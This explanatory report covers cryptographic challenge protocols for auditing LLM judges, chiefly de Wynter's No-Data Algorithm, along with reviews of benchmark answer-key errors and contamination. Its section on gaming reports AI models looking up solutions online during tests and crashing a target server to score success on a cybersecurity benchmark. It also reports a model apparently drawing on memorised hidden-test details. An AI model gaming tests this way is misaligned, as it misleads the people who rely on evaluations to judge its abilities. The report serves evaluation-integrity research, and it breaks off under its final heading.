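# Cryptographic challenge protocols for auditing AI evaluators and securing online benchmarks

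## What does it mean to audit an evaluator without an answer key?

An evaluator is a person, program or model that labels or scores the output of something else. A teacher marking essays is an evaluator, and so is a language model that grades other models' answers. AI developers rely heavily on model graders because human graders are slow and expensive, but someone still has to check the model graders. The usual way is to give the grader items with known correct labels (the answer key) and count how often its labels match.

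Cryptographic challenge protocols are a proposed alternative for cases where nobody has an answer key, or where nobody trusts the party that has it. The evaluator first commits to a claim that it cannot alter later, then has to answer questions that it could not have predicted. Cryptographers have studied how to check mathematical statements with unpredictable questions since the 1980s, but it is much less clear whether the method works for graders. Some of the same tools may also help protect online benchmarks and competitions against faked scores.

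### Judges, benchmarks and keys

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used as an evaluator. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and a context, such as instructions and grading criteria, and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a preference. Researchers mostly test judges by how closely they match human judgements, which the field often treats as the gold standard. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also lists known faults: a judge's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first, and judges tend to favour text they generated themselves.

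A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues split a benchmark's content into the questions, the answer key, the decision rule that matches an output to the key, and the aggregation that turns item scores into one number. In a coding benchmark, the key is usually a suite of tests that the submitted program must pass, rather than a list of answers.

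Having a key does not guarantee that the judge will use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced the reference answers given to LLM judges with ones that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. The judges often failed to grade by the reference they were given. The swapped references were artificial, and some looked implausible, so the result may overstate the problem in ordinary use. Still, a judge's grades can depart from its key, so the judge and the key need separate checks.

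### Why a trusted key is often missing

Sometimes nobody has produced the labels, which may be because annotation costs too much or the problem is a one-off. De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, gives market research, medicine and languages with little written data as examples, and tests a challenge protocol for LLM judges on a new West Frisian dataset.

In other cases no human knows the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 mathematical conjectures that were open as of August 2026 in *FrontierMath Erdős*. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the checker replaces the answer key. They tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Most subjects, including clinical summarization, have no comparable checker.

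In the remaining case, an answer key exists and people rely on it, but it is wrong. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so checking the key also takes a long time. An early Epoch AI analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, put known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems, assumed 10% to be safe, and used that assumption to estimate how many problems were beyond current models. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) had errors, of which Epoch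 AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty questions, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of wrong answers found. Outsiders can't easily work out the split because all but twelve of the problems are private. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark measures, funded its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

Coding benchmarks have fared no better. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source Python projects and runs hidden tests on its fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after a first audit, in which three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second audit, of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve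 in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found material faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

OpenAI picked the problems that its model kept failing, so that figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. In one problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't include that name, so a model that fixes the bug correctly but calls its function something else fails.

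OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of 731 public tasks. A second pass by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

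Some SWE-Bench Pro tests reject correct work, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on those 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then at least a tenth of the tasks are broken ones that a model still passed, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses at hidden requirements or prior knowledge of the solution.

Other benchmarks have smaller error rates. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on Arabic language models, wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on the exam benchmark ArabicMMLU to about 96%. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) traces errors in a medical-calculation benchmark to how its makers derived the answers. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one patient note, and a scoring script had counted one value twice.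 Physicians agreed with the error findings in all seven reviews, though that is a small sample. Such errors also spread, because new benchmarks reuse labels from old ones.

Most of these audits began with strong models disagreeing with the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) turns this idea into a statistic. Item response theory comes from psychological testing and models how likely a test-taker of a given ability is to answer a given question correctly. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, 81% of the items the method flagged were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The method directs human attention well, but it still needs humans who can tell whether the model or the key is right. When they cannot, the model that disputes the key is just another unaudited evaluator.

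### Contamination and gaming

Even a correct answer key becomes less useful when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This contamination makes the score partly a measure of memory. Truong and colleagues repeat a well-known example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. In its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models over fifteen turns to reveal SWE-bench material. All three reproduced the original fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter required by the hidden tests but not by the task description.

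Evaluators can have the same problem. A judge trained on a labelled test set will agree with the answer key on that set but may judge a new set poorly.

Gaming is broader and means raising a score without raising the ability that the test is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, for models that had done this. Some had looked up solutions on the internet during a test. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, some crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and the scoring program counted that as success. At least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark showed a success obtained by cheating, compared with well under 1% on the two public benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman classify the internet look-ups as "solution contamination".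 Look-ups are better kept separate from training-data contamination because the remedies differ. Cutting off the internet prevents look-ups but doesn't stop a model from recalling solutions it saw in training. Training-data contamination can also be unintentional, since a developer who trains on public code will include SWE-bench without trying.

### Fixing a claim in advance

Suppose an evaluator must label an item 0 or 1. The verifier, the party that poses the challenges and decides whether to accept, wants that label fixed before it asks anything, but the evaluator does not want to reveal it yet. The cryptographic part therefore begins with a commitment, a published value that, like a sealed envelope, fixes a message without revealing it.

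The simplest commitments use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any message into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable input from its output, or to find two inputs with the same output.

Publishing only the hash of a label doesn't hide it when there are just two possible labels, because anyone can hash both and see which result matches. For example, if the labels are written as the single characters 0 and 1, their SHA-256 hashes begin 5feceb66 and 6b86b273, respectively. The label is exposed even though the hash function is hard to invert, since nobody needs to invert it.

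The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the evaluator mixes into the message. The steps are as follows.

1. The evaluator draws a random salt s of 128 bits and keeps it secret.
2. It computes c = SHA-256(s followed by 1) and publishes c.
3. Later, to open the commitment, it publishes s and the label 1.
4. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it equals c.

Before the commitment is opened, anyone testing the guess "label 1" must also guess the salt, which has 2^128 possible values (about 3 × 10^38). This is called the hiding property. After c is published, an evaluator that wants to change its label to 0 must find another salt that, followed by 0, hashes to the same c. The best general method for finding two inputs with equal hashes takes around 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible, and this is called the binding property. Both properties depend on limits to computing power,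 so they are very strong practical guarantees but not absolute ones.

Small mistakes break the scheme. If the evaluator uses one salt for 500 items, every item with label 1 has the same hash, and opening one commitment reveals the labels of all the others. An evaluator can also publish two commitments for one item, one to each label, and later open whichever suits it. The verifier must therefore require a single commitment per item and check that the evaluator opens every one.

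### Interactive proofs

A commitment prevents a claim from being changed later, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. Two papers at the same conference independently founded the theory of testing claims by asking questions: Babai (1985), *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, and Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. In Babai's version, the wizard Merlin tries to convince King Arthur of a claim. Babai later described Merlin, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted", which is roughly how one might think of a very capable AI model.

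An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover, which may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, which has limited time and a source of random numbers. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the prover's statement. Goldwasser and colleagues impose two conditions. Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with overwhelming probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept except with a very small probability, called the soundness error. The verifier has to trust only its own random numbers. This randomness is essential because a prover that could predict the verifier's questions could prepare its answers in advance.

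The first example is small enough to do by hand. It uses the numbers below 15 that share no factor with 15 except 1, which are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. Squaring any of them and dividing by 15 leaves a remainder of 1 or 4, so those two numbers are called the squares. The prover claims that 2 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a number r from the list, finds the remainder of its square, and tosses a coin. On heads it sends that remainder, which is 1 or 4. On tails it sends twice the remainder, which is 2 or 8. The prover has to say which way the coin fell, and it can because the two cases never overlap.

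If the prover falsely claims that 4 is not a square, the verifier still sends 1 or 4 on heads. On tails it sends the square times 4, which is also 1 or 4, because 1 × 4 is 4 and 4 × 4 is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. Both numbers are equally likely whichever way the coin lands, so the prover guesses right half the time, however much computing power it has. The chance that it guesses right in all of twenty rounds is (1/2)^20, about one in a million. Anyone can list the squares when the modulus is 15, but when it is hundreds of digits long and the verifier does not know its factors, the verifier has no efficient way to tell alone whether a number is a square, though it can still check the prover's claim.

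In this example, the verifier must hide its coin. In Babai's version, Merlin, the prover, sees the coin tosses of Arthur, the verifier, so a protocol of that kind must rely on timing, with the prover making a statement before the random question arrives. A protocol that pairs a commitment with a later challenge follows the same order.

The definitions fit evaluators a little loosely. The 1985 soundness condition concerns false statements, but someone auditing a judge also wants to catch one that gives the right label by luck. The relevant soundness error is therefore the probability that a party without the claimed knowledge passes, and cryptographers call a protocol that keeps this probability small a proof of knowledge. Completeness is also a practical concern, because a judge that knows its subject but makes mistakes on 5% of challenges will pass twenty in a row only 36% of the time. The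 verifier can allow a few mistakes, but this increases the soundness error.

The soundness error also differs from the chance that an accepted party is a fraud, which depends on how many of the applicants are frauds. Suppose 1,000 evaluators apply, 10 of them know what they claim to know, and the soundness error is 1 in 64. The verifier accepts the 10 and, on average, about 15 of the other 990, so about 60% of the evaluators it accepts are frauds.

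### Zero knowledge is a separate property

A proof usually reveals more than that the statement is true. One can prove that a map has a route through every town exactly once by showing the route, but the verifier then learns the route. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues explain the idea with a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could have written an equally realistic conversation himself, without calling, the call gives him no knowledge. Formally, an efficient program must be able to produce, without the prover's help, exchanges that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones.

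An interactive proof can lack this property, as the coin-toss example does. A verifier that follows the rules learns nothing, since it already knows how its coin landed. But a dishonest verifier can skip the coin toss and send numbers of its choice, and the prover will tell it which are squares, which the verifier may be unable to compute itself. The protocol is still complete and sound. Goldwasser and colleagues needed a more complicated protocol to prevent this leak. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with an efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

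Writers on AI evaluation use the term "zero-knowledge proof" loosely. De Wynter calls the protocol inside the No-Data Algorithm "a type of zero-knowledge proof" but adds that it provides no privacy or secrecy. The protocol borrows the exchange of challenge and response from such proofs. Secrecy matters more to someone who runs a benchmark and wants to show that the marking was fair without publishing the answer key.

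### Four things a protocol might establish

It is easy to prove one thing with these tools and advertise another. Four claims in particular need separating:

1. Someone fixed a message before a given time.
2. A machine ran a computation as stated.
3. An answer is correct.
4. A party is competent.

A commitment on a dated public record proves that someone had fixed a message by that date, and suitable proofs can show that a machine ran a given program on given inputs. Neither shows that an answer is correct or that anyone is competent. If Epoch AI had published a hash of every FrontierMath problem and answer on the day of the first release, it could have shown later that it had altered nothing, but the errors would still have been there. Similarly, a testing service could prove that it ran the pylint tests on a submitted fix and that the fix failed, but the fix might still be correct and simply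 use a different function name than the tests expect.

The gap closes when a program can decide whether an answer is correct. If someone proves that the Lean checker accepted a proof, the theorem holds, provided that the checker is sound and the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. But programs can't decide correctness for most of what LLM judges grade.

Competence is harder still to establish, because it concerns questions that nobody has asked yet. One correct label out of two possible ones is weak evidence of it, and GPT-5.2's successes on near-impossible tasks show how a correct answer can come from memory. Competent parties also make mistakes. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes a zero-knowledge proof as strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it, but this shows knowledge of only one proof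 of one theorem. To establish competence, a verifier has to draw enough questions at random from the whole range that the claim covers and mark the replies, which ordinarily requires an answer key. The No-Data Algorithm is an attempt to mark them without one.

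## How does the No-Data Algorithm test an evaluator by challenges?

The No-Data Algorithm needs no answer key because it tests whether the evaluator can produce matching items. For each item, the evaluator must produce a second one that should get the same label for the same reasons. The verifier doesn't know the correct label of either item, but it can compare the two against a list of grading criteria, and it chooses at random which of two comparisons to make. If the evaluator keeps producing good matches, the verifier treats this as evidence that the evaluator knows how to label the items.

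*Labelling Data with Unknown References* (de Wynter, June 2025) introduced the No-Data Algorithm. The paper was retitled *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* in a February 2026 revision. The algorithm's name is slightly misleading, since it does need data in the form of unlabelled items and a rubric. De Wynter concedes in a plain-language summary, *The No-Data Algorithm* (July 2025), that "no-labels algorithm" would be technically correct.

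### Criteria, rubrics and aggregators

A criterion, c, is a yes-or-no question about an item, with the result 1 for yes and 0 for no. One of de Wynter's examples is whether a summary covers at least five key points of the original text. A rubric, C, is an ordered list of criteria, and C(x) is the string of results for an item x. If x meets only the first and third of three criteria, then C(x) = 101. An aggregator, σ, is the rule that turns this string into a label. A majority vote labels 101 as 1, but a stricter aggregator that requires all three criteria labels it as 0.

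De Wynter assumes that a true but unknown labelling f exists and that it consists of the rubric C followed by the aggregator σ: f(x) = σ(C(x)), or f = σC for short. De Wynter considers this a mild assumption, because an item must get its label for some reason, and if there are several reasons, something must combine them. The whole method depends on this assumption, because if f = σC, any two items with the same criterion results have the same label, whatever the aggregator is. A verifier can therefore tell that two labels are equal without knowing either.

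Both parties get the items and the rubric but not the labels or the aggregator. The evaluator claims to know f. Since the rubric is public, de Wynter treats this as a claim to know σ.

Some criteria combine several conditions, such as "starts with a zero or contains 10101, but not both" in the first experiment. An item can satisfy this criterion in two ways, and a result of 1 doesn't show which. De Wynter therefore defines a total rubric, C̄, which lists the separate conditions alongside the combined one. In the first experiment, the rubric has three criteria and the total rubric has five.

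### One round of the protocol

The core of the algorithm is the Evaluator-Verifier (EV) protocol, which de Wynter adapted from Babai's game between Arthur and Merlin. It takes one item x and runs for up to r rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The evaluator produces an item x′ that it takes to be similar to x, and a label y′ that should be the right label for both.
2. The evaluator fixes this pair and cannot change it until the round is over.
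3. The verifier picks one of two challenges, each with probability 1/2.
4. If x′ fails the challenge, the protocol stops and returns "failure". If x′ passes, the next round begins with a new x′.

After r passes in a row, the protocol returns "success". In both cases it also returns the evaluator's label.

The commitment in step 2 only requires the evaluator to fix x′ before the random challenge arrives, as in Babai's game. The protocol uses no hash or salt because the evaluator doesn't need to hide x′ and can show it as soon as it has produced it.

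In the structure challenge (de Wynter's Challenge 1), the verifier checks that for each relevant substring of x, some relevant substring of x′ gives the same result on every criterion in the total rubric C̄. In symbols, for every s in S(x) there must be a t in S(x′) such that c(s) = c(t) for all c in C̄. S(x) is the set of relevant substrings of x, which de Wynter leaves to be defined for each application. In the results challenge (Challenge 2), the verifier checks that the two whole items give the same string of results, C(x′) = C(x). De Wynter calls two items similar if they would pass both challenges. Neither challenge uses the label y′.

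### A worked item

The rubric for the first experiment has three criteria for a string of zeros and ones: it has an even number of ones, it starts with a zero or contains 10101 but not both, and it has more than five ones. The aggregator is a majority vote. For example, the string x = 0110110110 has six ones, starts with a zero and doesn't contain 10101, so it meets all three criteria. C(x) is therefore 111, and the label is 1.

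The table shows this string and three that an evaluator might offer as x′.

| String | Even number of ones | Starts with 0 | Contains 10101 | One of these two but not both | More than five ones | C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0110110110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 0111011010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 1010111010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 1011111100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 | 0 |

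The string 0111011010 passes either challenge. It has the same five results as x. If every sequence of consecutive digits counts as a relevant substring, each substring of x also corresponds to a substring of 0111011010 with the same results.

The string 1010111010 passes the results challenge, because its C is also 111. But it meets the combined criterion in the other way, by containing 10101 and starting with a one. The verifier would look in it for a stretch that starts with a zero and has six ones, as x as a whole does. The longest stretch that starts with a zero has only five ones, so the string fails the structure challenge.

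By contrast, 1011111100 passes the structure challenge but fails the results challenge. It passes the first because it contains the stretch 0111111, which starts with a zero, has six ones and lacks 10101, just like x, and because the other stretches of x have partners in it too. It fails the second because the whole string starts with a one and has seven ones, so its C is 001 and its label is 0.

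An evaluator that offers one of the last two strings passes the round only if the verifier happens to pick the challenge that string can meet. This is why de Wynter uses two challenges and hides the choice until the evaluator has fixed x′.

### From one item to a whole dataset

The No-Data Algorithm runs the EV protocol on every item in the dataset. If the protocol succeeds, the algorithm keeps the evaluator's label and records a 1. If the protocol fails, it records a 0 and changes the label to its opposite with probability φ, the flip probability. At the end it returns the labels and the recorded ones and zeros. The share of ones is the success rate, which de Wynter regards as the main output.

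Flipping is a crude way to correct labels. A failed challenge suggests that the label may be wrong, and with only two labels there is only one alternative. But the evaluator may have labelled the item correctly and then built a poor match for it, in which case flipping the label introduces an error. The person running the algorithm chooses φ in advance.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of items times the number of rounds per item. De Wynter used three rounds per item throughout, so a test set of 515 items takes at most 1,545 rounds, and fewer if some items fail early. For a dataset with k possible labels, de Wynter's method runs the algorithm k − 1 times, each time treating one label as 0 and all the others as 1.

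### The error bound and the accuracy bound

De Wynter says that an evaluator "lies" when it claims to know f but doesn't. The word doesn't imply intent. In the experiments, it also applies to a decision tree given strings from a dataset it never learned.

A lying evaluator escapes detection on an item with probability (1/4)^r after r rounds. For three rounds this is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. An evaluator that knows f can always produce a good x′, so it always passes.

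The proof covers two ways to lie. In one, the evaluator prepares for the structure challenge with an x′ whose substrings match those of x. If the verifier then picks the results challenge, the evaluator fails if C(x′) differs from C(x). If the two agree, the evaluator was lucky or does know f. In the other, the evaluator prepares for the results challenge and runs the same risk with the structure challenge. De Wynter holds that being able to pass both challenges amounts to knowing f, so a liar can prepare for only one. Each challenge comes up half the time, and De Wynter derives from this a 1/4 chance of escaping a round, without explaining the step.

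The second result concerns the labels that the algorithm returns. Let α be the evaluator's own accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers of the two labels. The expected accuracy of the returned labels is then

E[correct] ≤ 1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ + φ(1/4)^r).

Suppose the evaluator labels 76% of 1,000 items correctly, so it makes 240 mistakes, and φ = 0.1. With three rounds, the verifier catches about 236 of these mistakes and misses about 4. The algorithm flips a tenth of the caught labels, about 24, and every flip corrects a mistake. About 216 mistakes remain, so the bound is 78.4%.

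If the algorithm flipped every failed label (φ = 1), the same formula would give 99.6%. The figure is this high because the theorem assumes that the evaluator lies on exactly the items it mislabels, so a correct label never fails. De Wynter acknowledges that a tricky evaluator could guess the right label and still fail the challenges, but the theorem excludes this case on the grounds that nobody has a reason to trust an evaluator that cannot explain its guess.

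### The experiment with binary strings

The first experiment stayed close to the theory. De Wynter built two datasets of binary strings, each with a balanced test set of 498 strings, and used majority vote as the aggregator. The first dataset uses the rubric from the worked item. The second has three different criteria: the string contains 111, ends with a one, and contains 110001. The string 0110110110 meets none of these, so its label would be 0 under the second rubric, although it is 1 under the first.

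The two evaluators learned only the first rubric. One was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts items through a series of yes-or-no tests, which de Wynter trained on labelled strings from the first dataset. The other was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, whose prompt contained the rubric and five labelled examples. The verifier was a program that applied the correct rubric for each dataset. De Wynter simulated a lie with the second dataset, where the evaluator and the verifier used different rubrics.

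De Wynter had made the datasets, so the true labels were available for comparison, though the verifier did not use them. De Wynter also used the true labels to tune φ, which would be impossible in a real application.

The second experiment, on West Frisian, had the same design, with language models in both roles. The table gives the main results of both experiments as percentages. The West Frisian rows are for φ = 0.1.

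| Evaluator | Items | Rubric | Success rate | Evaluator's own accuracy | Accuracy of returned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Strings | Right | 100.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Decision tree | Strings | Wrong | 4.8 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| o3-mini | Strings | Right | 81.3 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| o3-mini | Strings | Wrong | 28.0 | 60.6 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | West Frisian | Right | 86.2 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
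| GPT-4.1 | West Frisian | Wrong | 1.2 | 51.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | West Frisian | Right | 35.0 | not given | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | West Frisian | Wrong | 2.1 | not given | 49.7 |

On the strings, the success rate separated the right rubric from the wrong one much better than accuracy did. The decision tree's accuracy differed by only eight points between the two datasets, but its success rate fell from 100% to under 5%. o3-mini's success rate fell from 81% to 28%.

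The decision tree passed every challenge on the first dataset while mislabelling more than a third of the strings. The component that produced x′ had access to the rubric, and de Wynter describes it as an oracle that convinced the verifier every time. Because the tree failed no challenges, the algorithm flipped none of its labels and returned them unchanged. De Wynter interprets a high success rate with low accuracy as a sign of an evaluator that is wrong but not lying.

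On the second dataset the algorithm flipped 46.4% of the tree's labels. De Wynter describes the experiment as using a φ of 0.4, which should have flipped only about 38%. The higher figure fits the value of 0.5 that appears in the paper's discussion. The value of φ doesn't affect the success rate, since the algorithm flips labels only after the EV protocol has ended.

### The experiment with West Frisian

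About half a million people speak West Frisian, and hardly any labelled data exists in it, which is the kind of case de Wynter designed the algorithm for. The new dataset has 1,015 entries, drawn at random from four existing datasets that cover general instructions, exam questions, programming tasks and real conversations with chatbots. Each entry pairs a prompt with a response from GPT-4o. Four native speakers translated and annotated the entries professionally. De Wynter used 500 of them to prepare the prompts and 515 for the test.

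The right rubric has six criteria. The response must be in West Frisian, make sense and suit the culture, be correct, be grammatical, not break off early, and follow the user's instructions exactly. The aggregator gives the label 1 only if the response meets all six. Under the wrong rubric, which measures almost unrelated things, the response must be in Dutch, include as many references to Dutch culture as possible, and have a section explicitly marked as a summary or conclusion.

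GPT-4.1 acted as both evaluator and verifier. As evaluator, it judged each entry against the rubric it had been given, then wrote a paraphrase of the prompt and response that should get the same results for the same reasons. As verifier, it judged the entry and the paraphrase against the correct rubric. In the theory, the criterion results are facts that both parties can look up, but here each party had to judge the criteria itself, and both used the same model. De Wynter found that GPT-4.1's judgements matched the human annotations for 89.5% of the individual criteria on average and 76.3% of the final labels.

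Across runs, the success rate was 86.2% to 87.8% with the right rubric and 1.2% to 1.4% with the wrong one. The gap is wide because an evaluator that aims for responses in Dutch will seldom produce one that the verifier accepts as West Frisian.

De Wynter ran the test with three values of φ and stresses that the success rate stayed steady. φ could not have affected it, because the algorithm flips labels after the protocol, so the small differences show how much results vary between runs. Accuracy fell as φ rose, from 76.9% at φ = 0.1 to 74.4% at 0.3 and 72.4% at 0.7. Since flipping more labels made them less accurate, many of the failed labels must have been right to begin with. In the plain-language summary, De Wynter advises ignoring the flipped labels, which are at best slightly better, and using the success rate.

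The weaker Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small open model with no known ability in West Frisian, gave an intermediate result when it took over as evaluator and GPT-4.1 remained the verifier. Its success rate was about 35% with the right rubric and 2% with the wrong one. De Wynter takes the 35% as a sign of incompetence and the 2% as a sign of deception.

### Choosing a match and writing one

The success rate depends heavily on how the evaluator comes up with x′. In the main experiment with strings, o3-mini chose x′ from five strings in the training set, and de Wynter made sure that at least one of them met the criteria. When o3-mini had to write a new string instead, its success rate with the right rubric fell from 81.3% to 55.4%. It still labelled 99.8% of the strings correctly, so its success rate fell because it had trouble writing matching strings.

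The same test shows how much damage flipping can do. In one run the algorithm flipped every failed label, 46.2% of the total, and accuracy dropped from 99.8% to 54.0%. (The table of results lists this run under φ = 0, which seems to reverse the algorithm's own convention.)

GPT-4o did worse at writing strings. Its success rate was about 6% with the right rubric and 34% with the wrong one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When it chose from five strings instead, the rates were in the expected order, at 28.7% with the right rubric and 10.8% with the wrong one. De Wynter also tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen at writing strings. Both had success rates below 20% with either rubric, but neither labelled the strings well even with the right rubric, with accuracies of 61% and 50%.

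### Three kinds of lying evaluator

De Wynter also built lying versions of the decision tree to test whether different lies produce different success rates. Each version also gave the wrong label one time in ten.

- The first version could produce the criterion results C(x) but not the results on the total rubric. Its success rate on the first dataset was about 17%.
- The second could find a string with the right label but knew nothing else about it. It succeeded on less than 1% of the strings.
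- The third knew how to pass both challenges but failed to do so one time in ten. De Wynter considers it the closest to how a language model behaves, and its success rate was 44%.

On the second dataset, which the tree had never learned, all three versions stayed below 5%.

A success rate of 44% is low for an evaluator that is right 90% of the time. Three rounds at 90% each would give 73%, or 53% if the wrong labels also caused separate failures at the same rate. An honest evaluator with ordinary faults may therefore get a success rate that looks poor, and de Wynter does not propose a threshold for distinguishing it from a dishonest one.

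The first lie is the reason for the total rubric. If no criterion combines several conditions, the total rubric is the same as the ordinary one, and according to de Wynter the evaluator always passes the structure challenge. An evaluator that does not know how its results came about can get more wrong when more criteria combine conditions.

### Three labels and looser matching

De Wynter's guarantee for more than two labels requires a separate run for every label except one. De Wynter tested whether a single run would be enough by repeating the West Frisian test with three labels. GPT-4.1's own accuracy was 71.8%, and the algorithm returned labels that were 66.0% correct at φ = 0.1, or 67.0% with flipping switched off. The success rate was only 39% with the right rubric, less than half the rate with two labels, and below 1% with the wrong rubric. A user who expected a good judge to score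 above 80% would therefore have rejected GPT-4.1 even with the right rubric. De Wynter conjectures, but does not prove, that a method requiring less computation could provide full guarantees.

Another variant relaxes the results challenge, since exact equality between C(x′) and C(x) is too strict for some applications. The verifier could instead accept an x′ whose results are close to those of x by some distance measure. De Wynter sketches this variant without testing it and notes that the error bound becomes weaker when the evaluator is likely to produce strings far from x.

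### Comparison with a panel of judges

When labels are missing, an obvious alternative is to ask several judges and see whether they agree. De Wynter combined GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen on the West Frisian data. With the right rubric, averaging their predictions produced labels with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the No-Data Algorithm, and a majority vote gave 75.5%.

De Wynter objects that the panel provides no reliable measure of trust. The judges gave the same label 72% of the time, but Cohen's κ, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39. By a common rule of thumb that is poor, although the labels were fairly good. With the wrong rubric, κ was 0.0, correctly indicating a problem. De Wynter argues that nobody could interpret such values without labelled data to calibrate them, whereas success rates of 86.2% and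 1.2% need no calibration. Those two rates are easy to tell apart, but de Wynter chose the prompts for this experiment with the help of 500 labelled entries, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm performs when there are no labels at all.

### How far the results reach

The experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, o3-mini from January 2025 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Current models would probably do better at writing matches, the older models' weakest area, but nobody seems to have published a test. De Wynter's homepage still listed the paper as a preprint in June 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

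De Wynter presents the algorithm only as a way to establish whether an evaluator deserves trust. It cannot recover labels that the evaluator doesn't know, since that would mean creating information out of nothing, and the user has to decide what success rate is high enough. De Wynter doesn't consider it circular to use GPT-4.1 to check GPT-4.1, because the model acts as verifier on a task for which de Wynter has already tuned it and as evaluator on a different one. De Wynter concedes, however, that this raises the question of what the results measure.

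Language models are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so a high success rate justifies trust only in one model with one prompt on one task. A new prompt needs a new test. De Wynter says the algorithm establishes trust in the prompt, not in the model.

De Wynter makes bolder claims in the July 2025 summary, calling the challenges "cryptographically secure". The protocol involves no encryption, so that phrase has to rest on the (1/4)^r bound. With three rounds, a liar has a 1 in 64 chance of passing on each item. Even if the bound is correct, the verifier would need 64 rounds per item to make this as unlikely as guessing a 128-bit salt. De Wynter also suggests that a more expensive successor could establish trust in the model itself, and that this could lead to online benchmarks "that cannot be gamed" for competitions between language models. The summary does not describe how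 such a benchmark would work.

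## Does passing the challenges show that the evaluator knows the answers?

Passing the challenges shows less than de Wynter claims. An evaluator that applies the public rubric the way the verifier does can pass every challenge, even if it has no method for turning the results into a label. An evaluator can also fail despite labeling items correctly. Nobody seems to have published a review of the proof, so the objections here are this report's own analysis of its printed definitions, except where the text cites another source.

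### The chance of surviving a round

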